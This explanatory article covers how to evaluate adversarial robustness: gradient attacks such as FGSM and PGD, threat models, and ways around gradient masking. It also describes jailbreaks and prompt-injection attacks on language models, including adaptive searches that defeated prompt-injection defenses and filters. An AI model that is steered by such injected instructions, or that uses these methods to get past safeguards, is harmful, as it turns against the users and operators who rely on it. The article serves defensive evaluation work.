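# How to evaluate adversarial robustness: common pitfalls and the principles for avoiding them

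## What a robustness evaluation measures, and why it is easy to get wrong

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning system to keep behaving correctly when someone deliberately searches for inputs that make it fail. In a robustness evaluation, the evaluator acts as the attacker, runs such a search and counts how often it succeeds. An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model produce a wrong or forbidden output. A defense is any change to a model or system intended to make such inputs harder to find. Systems that attackers may target include spam and malware filters, road-sign recognition in cars, and the language models behind chatbots and software agents.

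Researchers have published many defenses with evaluations that seemed to show they were secure, but other researchers soon broke most of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) attributes much of this to the difficulty of evaluating defenses, and later work still cites its guidance.

### How an attacker finds an adversarial example

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that hardly visible changes to a picture could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labeled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and shifted the pixel values by 0.007 on the classifier's scale,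 the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet labeled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

They found the change with a gradient. A classifier has a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Developers train a network by computing how the loss would change with each of the network's parameters, and then nudging the parameters so that it falls. The same computation works on the input: for every pixel, it shows whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. That list of slopes is the gradient with respect to the input. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by one small step in whichever direction raises the loss:

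$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $L$ the loss and $\nabla_x L$ the gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the step.

Such small steps are enough because their effects add up over many pixels. Suppose a single unit multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and sums the results, and the weights have average absolute value $m$. If every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them.

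One step is a crude search, since the gradient describes the loss only close to the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail, takes many smaller ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $t$ is the step number, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $S$ is the set of allowed changes. If a step moves the image outside the allowed region, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back. When no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, projection clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The search can end on different peaks of the loss, so attackers often run it from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points on each of several images and found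 that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they could not exclude an isolated higher peak that every run had missed.

Attacks on language models have other aims. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get help that the model should refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else targets the user by hiding instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads. These instructions are meant to divert the model from the user's task, perhaps to make it send out private data.

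Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested Prompt Sandwiching, a defense against prompt injection that repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model does not lose track of it. They first used the fixed attack texts of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for software agents. Attack success rates, the share of the attacker's goals that an attack achieves, were as low as 1% for this defense and a related one, Spotlighting. They then attacked the same two defenses using a search in which a language model kept proposing variations on the attack, and the rate rose above 95% for both. One successful injection presented the malicious task as a step that the user's request required, so repeating the request did not help.

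Jailbreaks show a similar pattern on much newer models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. All three models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the attacks that still succeeded were ones that adjusted from one attempt to the next.

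### Two definitions of robustness

To measure robustness, an evaluator must specify which inputs the attacker may use. For images, this is usually done with a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, which is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated distance measure. A common measure is the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value. With a budget of 8/255, no value may change by more than 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

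Carlini and colleagues set out two standard definitions. One is the expected worst-case loss within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{z\,:\,d(x,z)<\epsilon} L(f(z),y)\Big]$$

In this expression, $f(z)$ is the model's output on a changed input $z$, $L(f(z),y)$ is the loss of that output against the correct label $y$, and $d(x,z)$ is the distance between the original input $x$ and the changed one. The maximum is the highest loss among all changed inputs within the budget, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and labels from $P$, the distribution of natural data. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expression equals the share of inputs on which an attacker can force an error. One minus this share is the robust accuracy, the figure that most papers on image classifiers report.

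The alternative is the expected minimum distance to an adversarial example:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\min_{z\in A(x,y)} d(x,z)\Big]$$

The set $A(x,y)$ contains all inputs that count as adversarial examples for $x$. If any wrong label counts, it contains every $z$ with $f(z) \neq y$; if the attacker wants a particular wrong label $t$, it contains every $z$ with $f(z) = t$. The minimum is the distance from $x$ to the nearest of these inputs, and $\mathbb{E}$ again averages over the data, though some researchers use the median. Higher values are better, unlike with worst-case loss.

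The same two models can rank differently under these definitions. Suppose that the nearest adversarial examples for four test images are 1, 2, 6 and 7 steps away on model A, and 1, 5, 5 and 5 steps away on model B. The average distance is 4 steps for both models. With a budget of 4 steps, the attacker defeats two of the images on A and one on B, so robust accuracy is 50% for A and 75% for B. With a budget just above 5 steps, A stays at 50% but B falls to zero. A robust accuracy therefore means very little unless the budget is reported with it.

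Language model evaluations lack even a perturbation budget. A jailbreak may be any text, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that no distance measure for text is comparable to the $\ell_p$ distances used for images. Deciding whether an output is harmful also requires judgment, unlike checking whether an image is misclassified. Evaluators report an attack success rate, but they still want to measure the worst case over everything the attacker could try.

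### Why random testing misses the worst case

An ordinary accuracy test is cheap. A few hundred or a few thousand random examples give a good estimate of the average, because every example counts equally. A maximum is different, since one point among a vast number can decide it. Carlini and colleagues give the case of a system that fails on one input in a billion. An evaluator who tries a million random inputs will see a failure with probability

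$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^6} \approx 0.0009995,$$

or just under 0.1%. The other 99.9% of the time the system gets a clean record, identical to that of a system that never fails. A 95% chance of seeing even one failure would take about three billion tests.

Evaluators can't try every allowed input because there are too many. If each pixel of a 784-pixel image can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are $3^{784}$ variants, roughly $10^{374}$. The worst case is exactly defined, but in general nobody can compute it, so evaluators have to approximate it with a search.

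Random noise is a poor way to search for adversarial examples, as the linear unit above shows. Steps that follow the gradient all push the sum the same way and add up to $\epsilon m n$. Steps in random directions mostly cancel out, and with weights of equal size their typical total is only $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$. For 784 pixels, following the gradient therefore changes the sum 28 times as much within the same budget. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. They described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits.

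An adversarial test therefore has to build its inputs from the model under test. Carlini's *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* shows this as a one-line code change. The new line scores the model on the output of an attack instead of on a fixed set of test inputs. The attack takes those inputs and the model as arguments, and the test result depends on how good the attack is.

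### What a failed attack shows

One valid adversarial example shows that the model fails on that input. A failed search is weaker evidence, because the score is the same whether no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack was too weak to find one. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) describes this asymmetry in all of computer security, where observation can show that a system is insecure but can never show that an arbitrary system is secure.

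An attack finds either an allowed input, whose loss is at most the true maximum, or an adversarial example, whose distance from the original input is at least the true minimum. Either way, the model looks at least as robust as it is, so the robust accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Only a mathematical proof, known as certified robustness, gives a lower bound.

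Mądry and colleagues' results show how loose such a bound can be. They trained a classifier on adversarial examples generated by PGD throughout training, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was about 64% against black-box attacks, in which the attacker does not have the model's parameters, and 46% against PGD with white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model. Anyone who had run only the black-box attacks and then claimed robustness against a fully informed attacker would have overstated the accuracy by 18 points, and nothing in their data would have revealed the mistake. The 46% is also only an upper bound, because, as Mądry and colleagues wrote, one can never be certain that an attack has found the most adversarial example.

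The error from a weak attack always favors the defense, and a larger test set only reproduces it more precisely. Experimenters are more used to sampling error, which can push accuracy up or down and shrinks with more test images. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato et al., 2018) treats the score under any fixed attack as a proxy for the true risk, relevant only to the extent that one would expect the attack to find adversarial examples if they exist.

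Some errors instead make a defense look worse than it is, such as an attack that exceeds its own budget or a scoring rule that counts harmless replies as jailbreaks. The benchmarking consortium MLCommons notes in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) that choices outside the attacks could still affect results in earlier work.

A defense can also easily defeat any particular attack without becoming more secure. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, compared this to repairing a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. After someone breaks it by shifting the letters back, the designer changes the shift to 14. The old attack now fails, but the new cipher is just as easy to break. A defense can stop PGD in the same way by accident, for instance by making the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. The developers, who have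 spent months on the defense, are then inclined to take the failed attack as evidence that it works.

### The 2019 guidance

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* grew out of the advice in that 2018 post, which Carlini first gave in a conference talk after a re-evaluation found that more than half of the defenses published at one conference were inadequate. The post now directs readers to the paper. The paper has nine authors, then at Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen, and Goodfellow and Mądry are among them. Several of them had built well-known attacks or defenses. Goodfellow co-invented the fast gradient sign method, which the paper warns evaluators never to use as their only attack.

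The authors give three common reasons for studying robustness:

- to defend a system against people who will really attack it;
- to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, since a system that withstands a determined adversary is unlikely to fail through bad luck;
- to measure how far machine learning is from human abilities, because small changes that hardly trouble a person can push an otherwise superhuman classifier down to random guessing.

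The reason for evaluating robustness affects what kind of attacker to assume. Someone protecting a spam filter whose parameters are secret may reasonably assume that the attacker has no direct access to the model, but someone studying the worst case for a car's vision system can't justify that assumption. All three purposes still require an estimate of the maximum vulnerability, which requires a strong attack.

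The paper's checklist has three tiers. Common severe flaws can invalidate a robustness claim. They include omitting the threat model (a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities under which the defense claims to hold) and failing to design attacks for the particular defense. Common pitfalls can hide a defense's weakness but don't apply to every kind of defense. Examples are stopping an attack before it has converged and mishandling a defense that relies on randomness. Special-case pitfalls apply to even fewer evaluations. Remedies for them include trying thousands of random perturbations per input and attacking the model again with parts of the defense removed. Carlini and colleagues included each item because they knew of several broken evaluations in which following it would have exposed the flaw.

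*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* includes a checklist that covers past mistakes, and its authors expected other flaws to become more common later. They dated the checklist 18 February 2019 and published the paper as a living document, with its source files open to corrections. They also called the checklist's items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They wrote that a worthless defense could probably pass every item, while some of the strongest defenses then known, including that of Mądry and colleagues, did not satisfy them all. The first entry under severe flaws is an instruction not to follow the list mindlessly.

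## Stating a claim that an attack can refute

A claim that a defense makes image classifiers robust to adversarial examples cannot be tested unless the developers specify which attacks count. If an attacker may replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and count the answer "dog" as an error, every classifier fails. If the developers may dismiss each successful attack afterwards as unfair, no attack can refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat the threat model as part of the defense. They write that without one, a proposed defense is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

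### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

The attacker's goal determines which outputs count as a success. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Untargeted attacks are easier, so a claim to withstand them is stronger. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defenses from one machine learning conference. They used targeted attacks on ImageNet, a photograph collection whose labels distinguish many dog breeds, because mislabeling a German shepherd as a Doberman may not mean much. Sometimes only one kind of error helps the attacker. A malware author wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and gains nothing when a harmless program is flagged.

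Capabilities are what the attacker may change, and by how much. For images, the limit is usually a perturbation budget. For malware, the size of the change hardly matters as long as the program still does its damage. Capabilities also include where the attacker can make changes. Most image research lets the attacker set pixel values directly, whereas a malware author edits a program and may not know which features the detector computes from it. Carlini and colleagues leave out attackers who can plant a backdoor in the model or flip bits in its stored weights, since defenses against adversarial examples are not designed to stop them.

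The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are too coarse to specify what the attacker knows. Athalye and colleagues separately list the model's architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, any randomness used at test time, and whether the attacker can query the model and, if so, sees full scores or only the top label. They expect a convincing threat model to give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access.

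Their example of a complete claim is 90% accuracy within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. With the data and the goal filled in, the announcement above might become:

> The released model correctly labels at least 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images, even if an attacker with full knowledge of the model and the defense changes each pixel value by up to 0.031 (on a scale from 0 to 1) to cause any wrong label.

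An attack that follows these rules and lowers accuracy to 80% refutes the claim. The developers must also specify the defense completely, preferably by releasing the code and the trained model. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses they studied as attacking them.

### Attacks outside the stated rules

An attack refutes a robustness claim only if it stays within the threat model that the developers stated. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense whose developers claim robustness to changes of at most 1.5 in $\ell_2$ distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). Someone then finds adversarial examples in which no pixel changes by more than 0.1. Changing all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 5.5, far above the claimed limit. The finding is useful because it shows that the defense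 may have limited practical value, but it doesn't refute the original claim.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ran an attack of this kind on a model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to classify handwritten digits. The model's defense covered changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and many researchers had failed to break it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues changed the background freely, leaving only the digit and the pixels next to it untouched, and accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well, needed no knowledge of the model, and took a median of six queries to produce an error. A person could still read the digits. Mądry and colleagues had made no claim about such changes, so the attacks did not refute them, but the result matters to anyone hoping to build a filter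 for abusive images with the same method.

### The dispute over small perturbations

Gilmer and colleagues used the experiment to support a wider objection. Dozens of papers had justified their defenses as security measures while testing them only against small $\ell_p$ changes ($\ell_p$ is the family of distances that includes $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$). To see which real attackers would accept such a limit, they sorted attackers by what they may submit:

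- a change to a given input that no person could detect;
- any change that preserves the content, as when someone streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and crops the picture to escape a copyright filter;
- any input that does not look suspicious, such as a disguise worn past security guards;
- any input with the required payload, such as spam that still advertises or malware that still runs;
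- any input at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone with a fake face.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no compelling real example of an attacker who must keep changes imperceptible, which is the setting that a small perturbation budget matches most closely. In the usual illustration, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, but the attacker could knock the sign over instead. Small $\ell_p$ distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet it usually produces a large distance.

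They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defenses made this attack easier by lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed and argued that the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them. The fast gradient sign method, for example, reaches only a tiny part of the input space, but it almost always finds an error there on an undefended model.

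Later work looked at what real attackers do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which had classified some 9,000 web pages with low confidence in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Of the rest, the ones they examined used tricks known for decades. They also describe Facebook's spam detection, where a spammer had to get past several layers of machine learning and other methods. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, point out that researchers often study a model in isolation although companies run it inside a larger pipeline.

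This evidence is suggestive but has gaps. Victims rarely learn how an attacker arrived at an input, so a public database would probably miss gradient-based attacks. The phishing sample contained only pages that had made the detector hesitate, so it would have excluded any adversarial page that fooled the detector with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." The argument continues in network security, where *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) uses the lack of known cases to question whether resource-intensive defenses against gradient attacks on intrusion detectors are worthwhile.

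Carlini and colleagues concede much of the objection. They call the $\ell_p$ threat model "highly limited" and agree that robustness under it does not imply robustness against more realistic attackers. They defend it by arguing that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly also fail against attackers with more freedom. Small-perturbation robustness would then be necessary for security, and it can be defined exactly.

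The reply works well for images, since an attacker who is allowed to repaint the background is also allowed to make tiny changes to it. It is weaker for malware and network traffic. A small change to the numbers a malware detector computes may not correspond to any working program, so a model could fail the $\ell_p$ test on inputs that no real attacker can produce. The reply also doesn't show that solving the small problem helps with the large one. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best defenses against $\ell_p$ changes by 2018 optimized that metric directly, and their robustness did not seem to carry over to other threat models.

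Evaluators have a reason to use gradients even if real attackers never do, because gradients can quickly reveal weaknesses that a patient attacker might find by guessing. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) treats trying random changes and keeping the best as much the same search, with a less efficient way of choosing candidates. Under the 2019 checklist, developers should justify any $\ell_p$ bound, and should model a realistic adversary if they present the defense as a security measure.

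### What the defender may keep secret

An attacker with full knowledge of a model can always ignore that knowledge and send queries like anyone else. Every black-box attack is therefore also open to a white-box attacker. If $B$ and $W$ are the sets of attacks available to the two, and the goal and the budget are the same, then $B \subseteq W$ and

$$\max_{a \in B} \text{success}(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in W} \text{success}(a).$$

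A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack. The converse is not true, since Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier held up much better under black-box attack than white-box. This comparison is between the strongest attacks of each kind, so an evaluator who runs only one weak white-box attack can't conclude anything about black-box attackers.

Security engineers have long held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, named after a nineteenth-century cryptographer. In modern ciphers, for example, the algorithm is public and only the key is secret. Developers may object that real attackers won't know how their defense works, but the principle rules out relying on that. Carlini and colleagues apply it to black-box threat models too, so an attacker may lack the model's weights but still knows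 the defense algorithm.

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" allows a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if it meets two conditions. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily after a leak, and an attacker must not be able to learn anything about the secret by querying the system. A cipher key meets both conditions. The design of a defense fails the first, because developers can't invent a new design after every leak.

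Randomness shows how the conditions work. Suppose that the defender picks one random vector $r$ and adds it to every output of a classifier $f$, so that users see

$$g(x) = f(x) + r.$$

An attacker who knows $f$ can query the system once on any input $x$ and recover the vector $r = g(x) - f(x)$. If the defender chooses a new vector, one more query reveals that too. If the system instead draws fresh noise at every use, subtraction reveals only a value that has already been used, and the next draw is independent of it. Fresh randomness is therefore an acceptable secret, even if the attacker knows the distribution of the noise. The same two conditions apply to language model defenses that rely on a hidden prompt.

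Even when a defense can reasonably keep something secret from the attacker, the secret may not protect it. Athalye and colleagues tested a defense that rebuilt each image through random transformations, whose developers considered the attacker's ignorance of the random choices "particularly crucial". Athalye and colleagues left those choices secret, searched for image changes that worked on average over many possible draws, and reduced accuracy to zero.

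### Limits on the attacker's computation

Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to cap an attacker's computing power artificially, for example at a few thousand attack steps. If adversarial examples take one second to find on one model and ten seconds on another, but the attacker finds them equally often, the second model is no more robust. Carlini and colleagues add that few reasonable threat models describe an attacker who can compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.

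One of the nine defenses in the 2018 study resized each image at random and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, which gave about 12,500 combinations. Its developers attacked it using a small, fixed set of these combinations and reported 32.8% accuracy. They called an attack over a larger set "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues took a new random sample of combinations at each step of their attack, so they didn't need to try them all, and accuracy fell to 0%.

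Cryptographers do rely on attackers having limited computing power, but with a far larger margin. A 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion a second would need around $10^{19}$ years to try them all. Each additional bit doubles that time while adding almost no computation for the defender. Nasr and colleagues accept defenses whose security rests on hardness of this kind, but not a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can overcome in 24 hours.

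Apruzzese and colleagues argue that any attack succeeds given enough resources, so a defender's real aim is to increase the resources an attack requires. They also argue that a defense that stops only poorly informed attackers has value because such attackers are more common. But the resources an attack requires are hard to measure. Query counts, for example, leave out the hours that people put in. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first.

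The two positions are compatible if developers claim a minimum attack cost. A cheaper attack can refute the claim that an attack costs at least \$10,000, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates attack costs in dollars. The mistake is to stop an attack early and then report the result as robustness against an attacker with full access.

### What changes for language models

A threat model for a language model has more to specify. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

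| Access | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|
| White-box | The parameters, internal states and gradients |
| Black-box with scores | The model's scores or probabilities for possible outputs, but no gradients |
| Generation only | The final text |

Users of a commercial chatbot often see only its outputs, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model has its weights and can also retrain it. Rando and colleagues point out that retraining would be a trivial attack on an image classifier, since an attacker could just train it to perform badly. But someone who wants dangerous information from a language model doesn't mind damaging its other abilities, so retraining is a serious threat. Anyone who claims that an open-weight model is robust therefore has to state whether the claim covers retraining.

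Many products also put a filter in front of the model or behind it. Attacks are easier when the attacker can see the filter's verdict and its confidence, because a score shows when an attempt is getting closer to succeeding. When Nasr and colleagues fed both back to their automated attack on four prompt-injection filters, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Those rates are for an attacker who sees the scores. If a product hides them, its developers should still ask, under Kerckhoffs' principle, whether an attacker could run a copy of the filter elsewhere.

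The claim should also state the number of attempts. If each attempt against a model independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. *Fair ASR* (2026) reports that many jailbreak evaluations do not control for differences in attack budget, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives every technique within a category the same number of queries for this reason.

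*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) specifies such a threat model in full. It covers distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the answers of a more capable one, and defenses that alter the answers to make them worse training material. The attacker has a query budget, a data budget (the number of different prompts available) and an interface profile, which lists features such as whether a user can dictate the start of the model's reply. Computation on the attacker's own machines is unlimited, because the provider can limit queries but cannot control what happens to the answers afterwards. Allowing this local processing changed the conclusion about a published defense called antidistillation sampling. Its altered answers often contained repetitive passages, and deleting these before training made the copied model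 significantly more accurate than the original evaluation had reported. The attacker needed no extra queries and no knowledge of the defense.

Harm is harder to define than access. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando et al.) attributes part of the difficulty to the lack of an original input to compare against. Replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier, so researchers had to limit how much an attack could change the image. A language model should never give out instructions for a weapon, whatever the input, so there is no original text to stay close to. There is also no agreed line between real attacks and trivial ones. For example, a user who pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it gets a harmful output without revealing any new weakness.

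Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, add that benchmark scores reflect differences in policy as well as robustness. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although certain models were never trained to refuse it and may do it without any attack. The researchers propose testing narrow problems one at a time. One test is whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which software can detect far more reliably than harm in general. For another, developers train a model to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a hidden trigger. The evaluator then knows that a successful input exists, so a failed search shows a weakness in the attack.

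Researchers may solve a well-defined problem but miss the real threat. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that people, not automated attacks, discovered that putting harmful requests into the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models of the time. Rando and colleagues would keep both kinds of work, but want each paper to state whether it studies a real security problem or a well-defined scientific one. They argue that if the field can't make progress on carefully scoped problems, it has little hope with vaguer ones. That is plausible, but the history of $\ell_p$ defenses gives some reason to doubt that success on the scoped problem will transfer.

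Prompt injection is easier to define than harm because the attacker often wants a specific action, and an evaluator can check whether it happened. For instance, a developer could claim that a named version of an email agent forwards a private message in at most 5% of a published set of tasks. The claim would apply to an attacker who controls one incoming email, knows the whole defense, sees only the agent's replies and may try 1,000 times per task. It has no perturbation budget, because the attacker may write anything in that email, but an attack that succeeds in 20% of the tasks under those conditions would still refute it.

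## When the attack gets no useful gradient

PGD finds adversarial examples by following the gradient, so it stalls when the gradient is zero and moves in unhelpful directions when the gradient is wrong or noisy. Gradient masking means that a model's gradients do not help an attacker even though adversarial examples exist.

Masking can arise by accident. If developers train a classifier only on adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method, its loss may become curved around each image, so that the local gradient points in an unhelpful direction. The one-step attack then fails, although a longer search may still succeed. A loss function that goes flat when the model is very confident can have a similar effect. Athalye and colleagues use a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for masking that a defense's design necessarily causes. They found three causes, which they call shattered,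 stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients, and developed a way around each.

### Shattered gradients

Many defenses put a preprocessor $g$ in front of a classifier $f$, so the system computes $f(g(x))$. The preprocessor might compress the image as a JPEG or reduce the number of color levels, in the hope of removing the attacker's small changes. If its output changes only in jumps, its derivative is zero between the jumps and undefined at them. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole system is then zero or undefined too. This is called a shattered gradient, and numerical instability can also cause it.

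Athalye and colleagues' remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real preprocessor when computing the model's output (the forward pass), but replaces it with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient (the backward pass). A preprocessor that is meant to leave clean images nearly unchanged satisfies $g(x) \approx x$, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. This gives

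$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

In words, the attacker evaluates the classifier's own gradient at the preprocessed image and applies it to the original one.

Suppose that an image has a single pixel with value $x$. The preprocessor rounds it to the nearest tenth to give $z$, and the classifier computes the score $10(z - 0.45)$, where a positive score means the wrong label. At $x = 0.42$, the rounded value is 0.4 and the score is −0.5. A slightly larger or smaller $x$ still rounds to 0.4, so the true gradient is zero and PGD never moves. With BPDA, the attacker treats the rounding as the identity and gets a gradient of 10, which shows that $x$ should go up. Two steps of 0.02 are enough:

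| | $x$ | Rounded value | Score | True gradient | BPDA gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.42 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| After one step | 0.44 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| After two steps | 0.46 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 10 |

The first step does not change the score, so an attacker who kept only steps that improved it would have stopped there.

The forward pass has to stay exact. If the classifier's threshold were 0.43 instead of 0.45, an attacker who left out the rounding on both passes would stop at $x = 0.44$ with an apparent score of +0.1. The real system would round this to 0.4 and give −0.3, so the attack would fail. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both passes was many times less effective against some defenses and completely ineffective against others.

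### Thermometer encoding

The identity function is a poor substitute for a preprocessor that changes the form of its input. Thermometer encoding, a defense from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding was meant to break the linear behavior that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

The developers knew that ordinary gradient descent would not work on such an encoding, so they built their own attack. A CIFAR-10 classifier with the encoding had 50% accuracy under that attack at a budget of 0.031. Training the classifier on adversarial examples from the attack as well raised accuracy to 80%, by far the best result at the time. But their own results gave reason to doubt that figure, because adversarial examples made on a different model, without access to the defended one, lowered accuracy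 to 67%. A white-box attacker should do at least as well as a black-box one.

Athalye and colleagues applied BPDA with a stand-in that keeps the shape of the encoding. For level $k$ out of $l$, it replaces the one or zero with

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big),$$

which is the amount by which the pixel exceeds that level's threshold. For 0.66 and ten levels, the values are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36 and so on down to 0.06, followed by zeros. Unlike the original digits, they change smoothly with the pixel.

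With this gradient, the classifier that used only the encoding fell to 1% accuracy at half the budget and 0% at the full one, no better than a standard model. The version that also used adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%. Mądry and colleagues' classifier, which uses adversarial training without the encoding, keeps 47% at the same budget, so adding the encoding made the model less robust. According to Athalye and colleagues, the network had learned to resist the developers' comparatively weak attack but was never trained on the adversarial examples that a stronger one would find.

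An attacker can also avoid using the defense's gradient. In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) added various amounts of random noise to the images they wanted to attack and recorded the defended model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. They trained an ordinary network to reproduce those logits, found adversarial examples for it by gradient descent, and used them on the defended model. This worked against thermometer encoding even though the attacker did not know the model was defended.

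A gradient can exist and still be useless. One detector in Athalye and colleagues' study measures how far an image lies from its nearest neighbors in the network's internal layers. Gradient descent pulls the image toward its current neighbors, but the neighbors change as the image moves, so the direction soon becomes wrong. Athalye and colleagues instead attacked the classifier alone, ignoring the detector, and aimed for adversarial examples that the classifier would mislabel with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

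### Randomized defenses

Some defenses make random choices each time they classify an image, for example by resizing it or switching off part of the network. The gradient then depends on the draw, and a step that helps against one draw may not help against the next. Athalye and colleagues' remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), a method from earlier work by Athalye and others. The attacker maximizes the average loss over the defense's random choices. If $t$ is a random transformation from a distribution $T$, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and a sample of $k$ draws estimates it:

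$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

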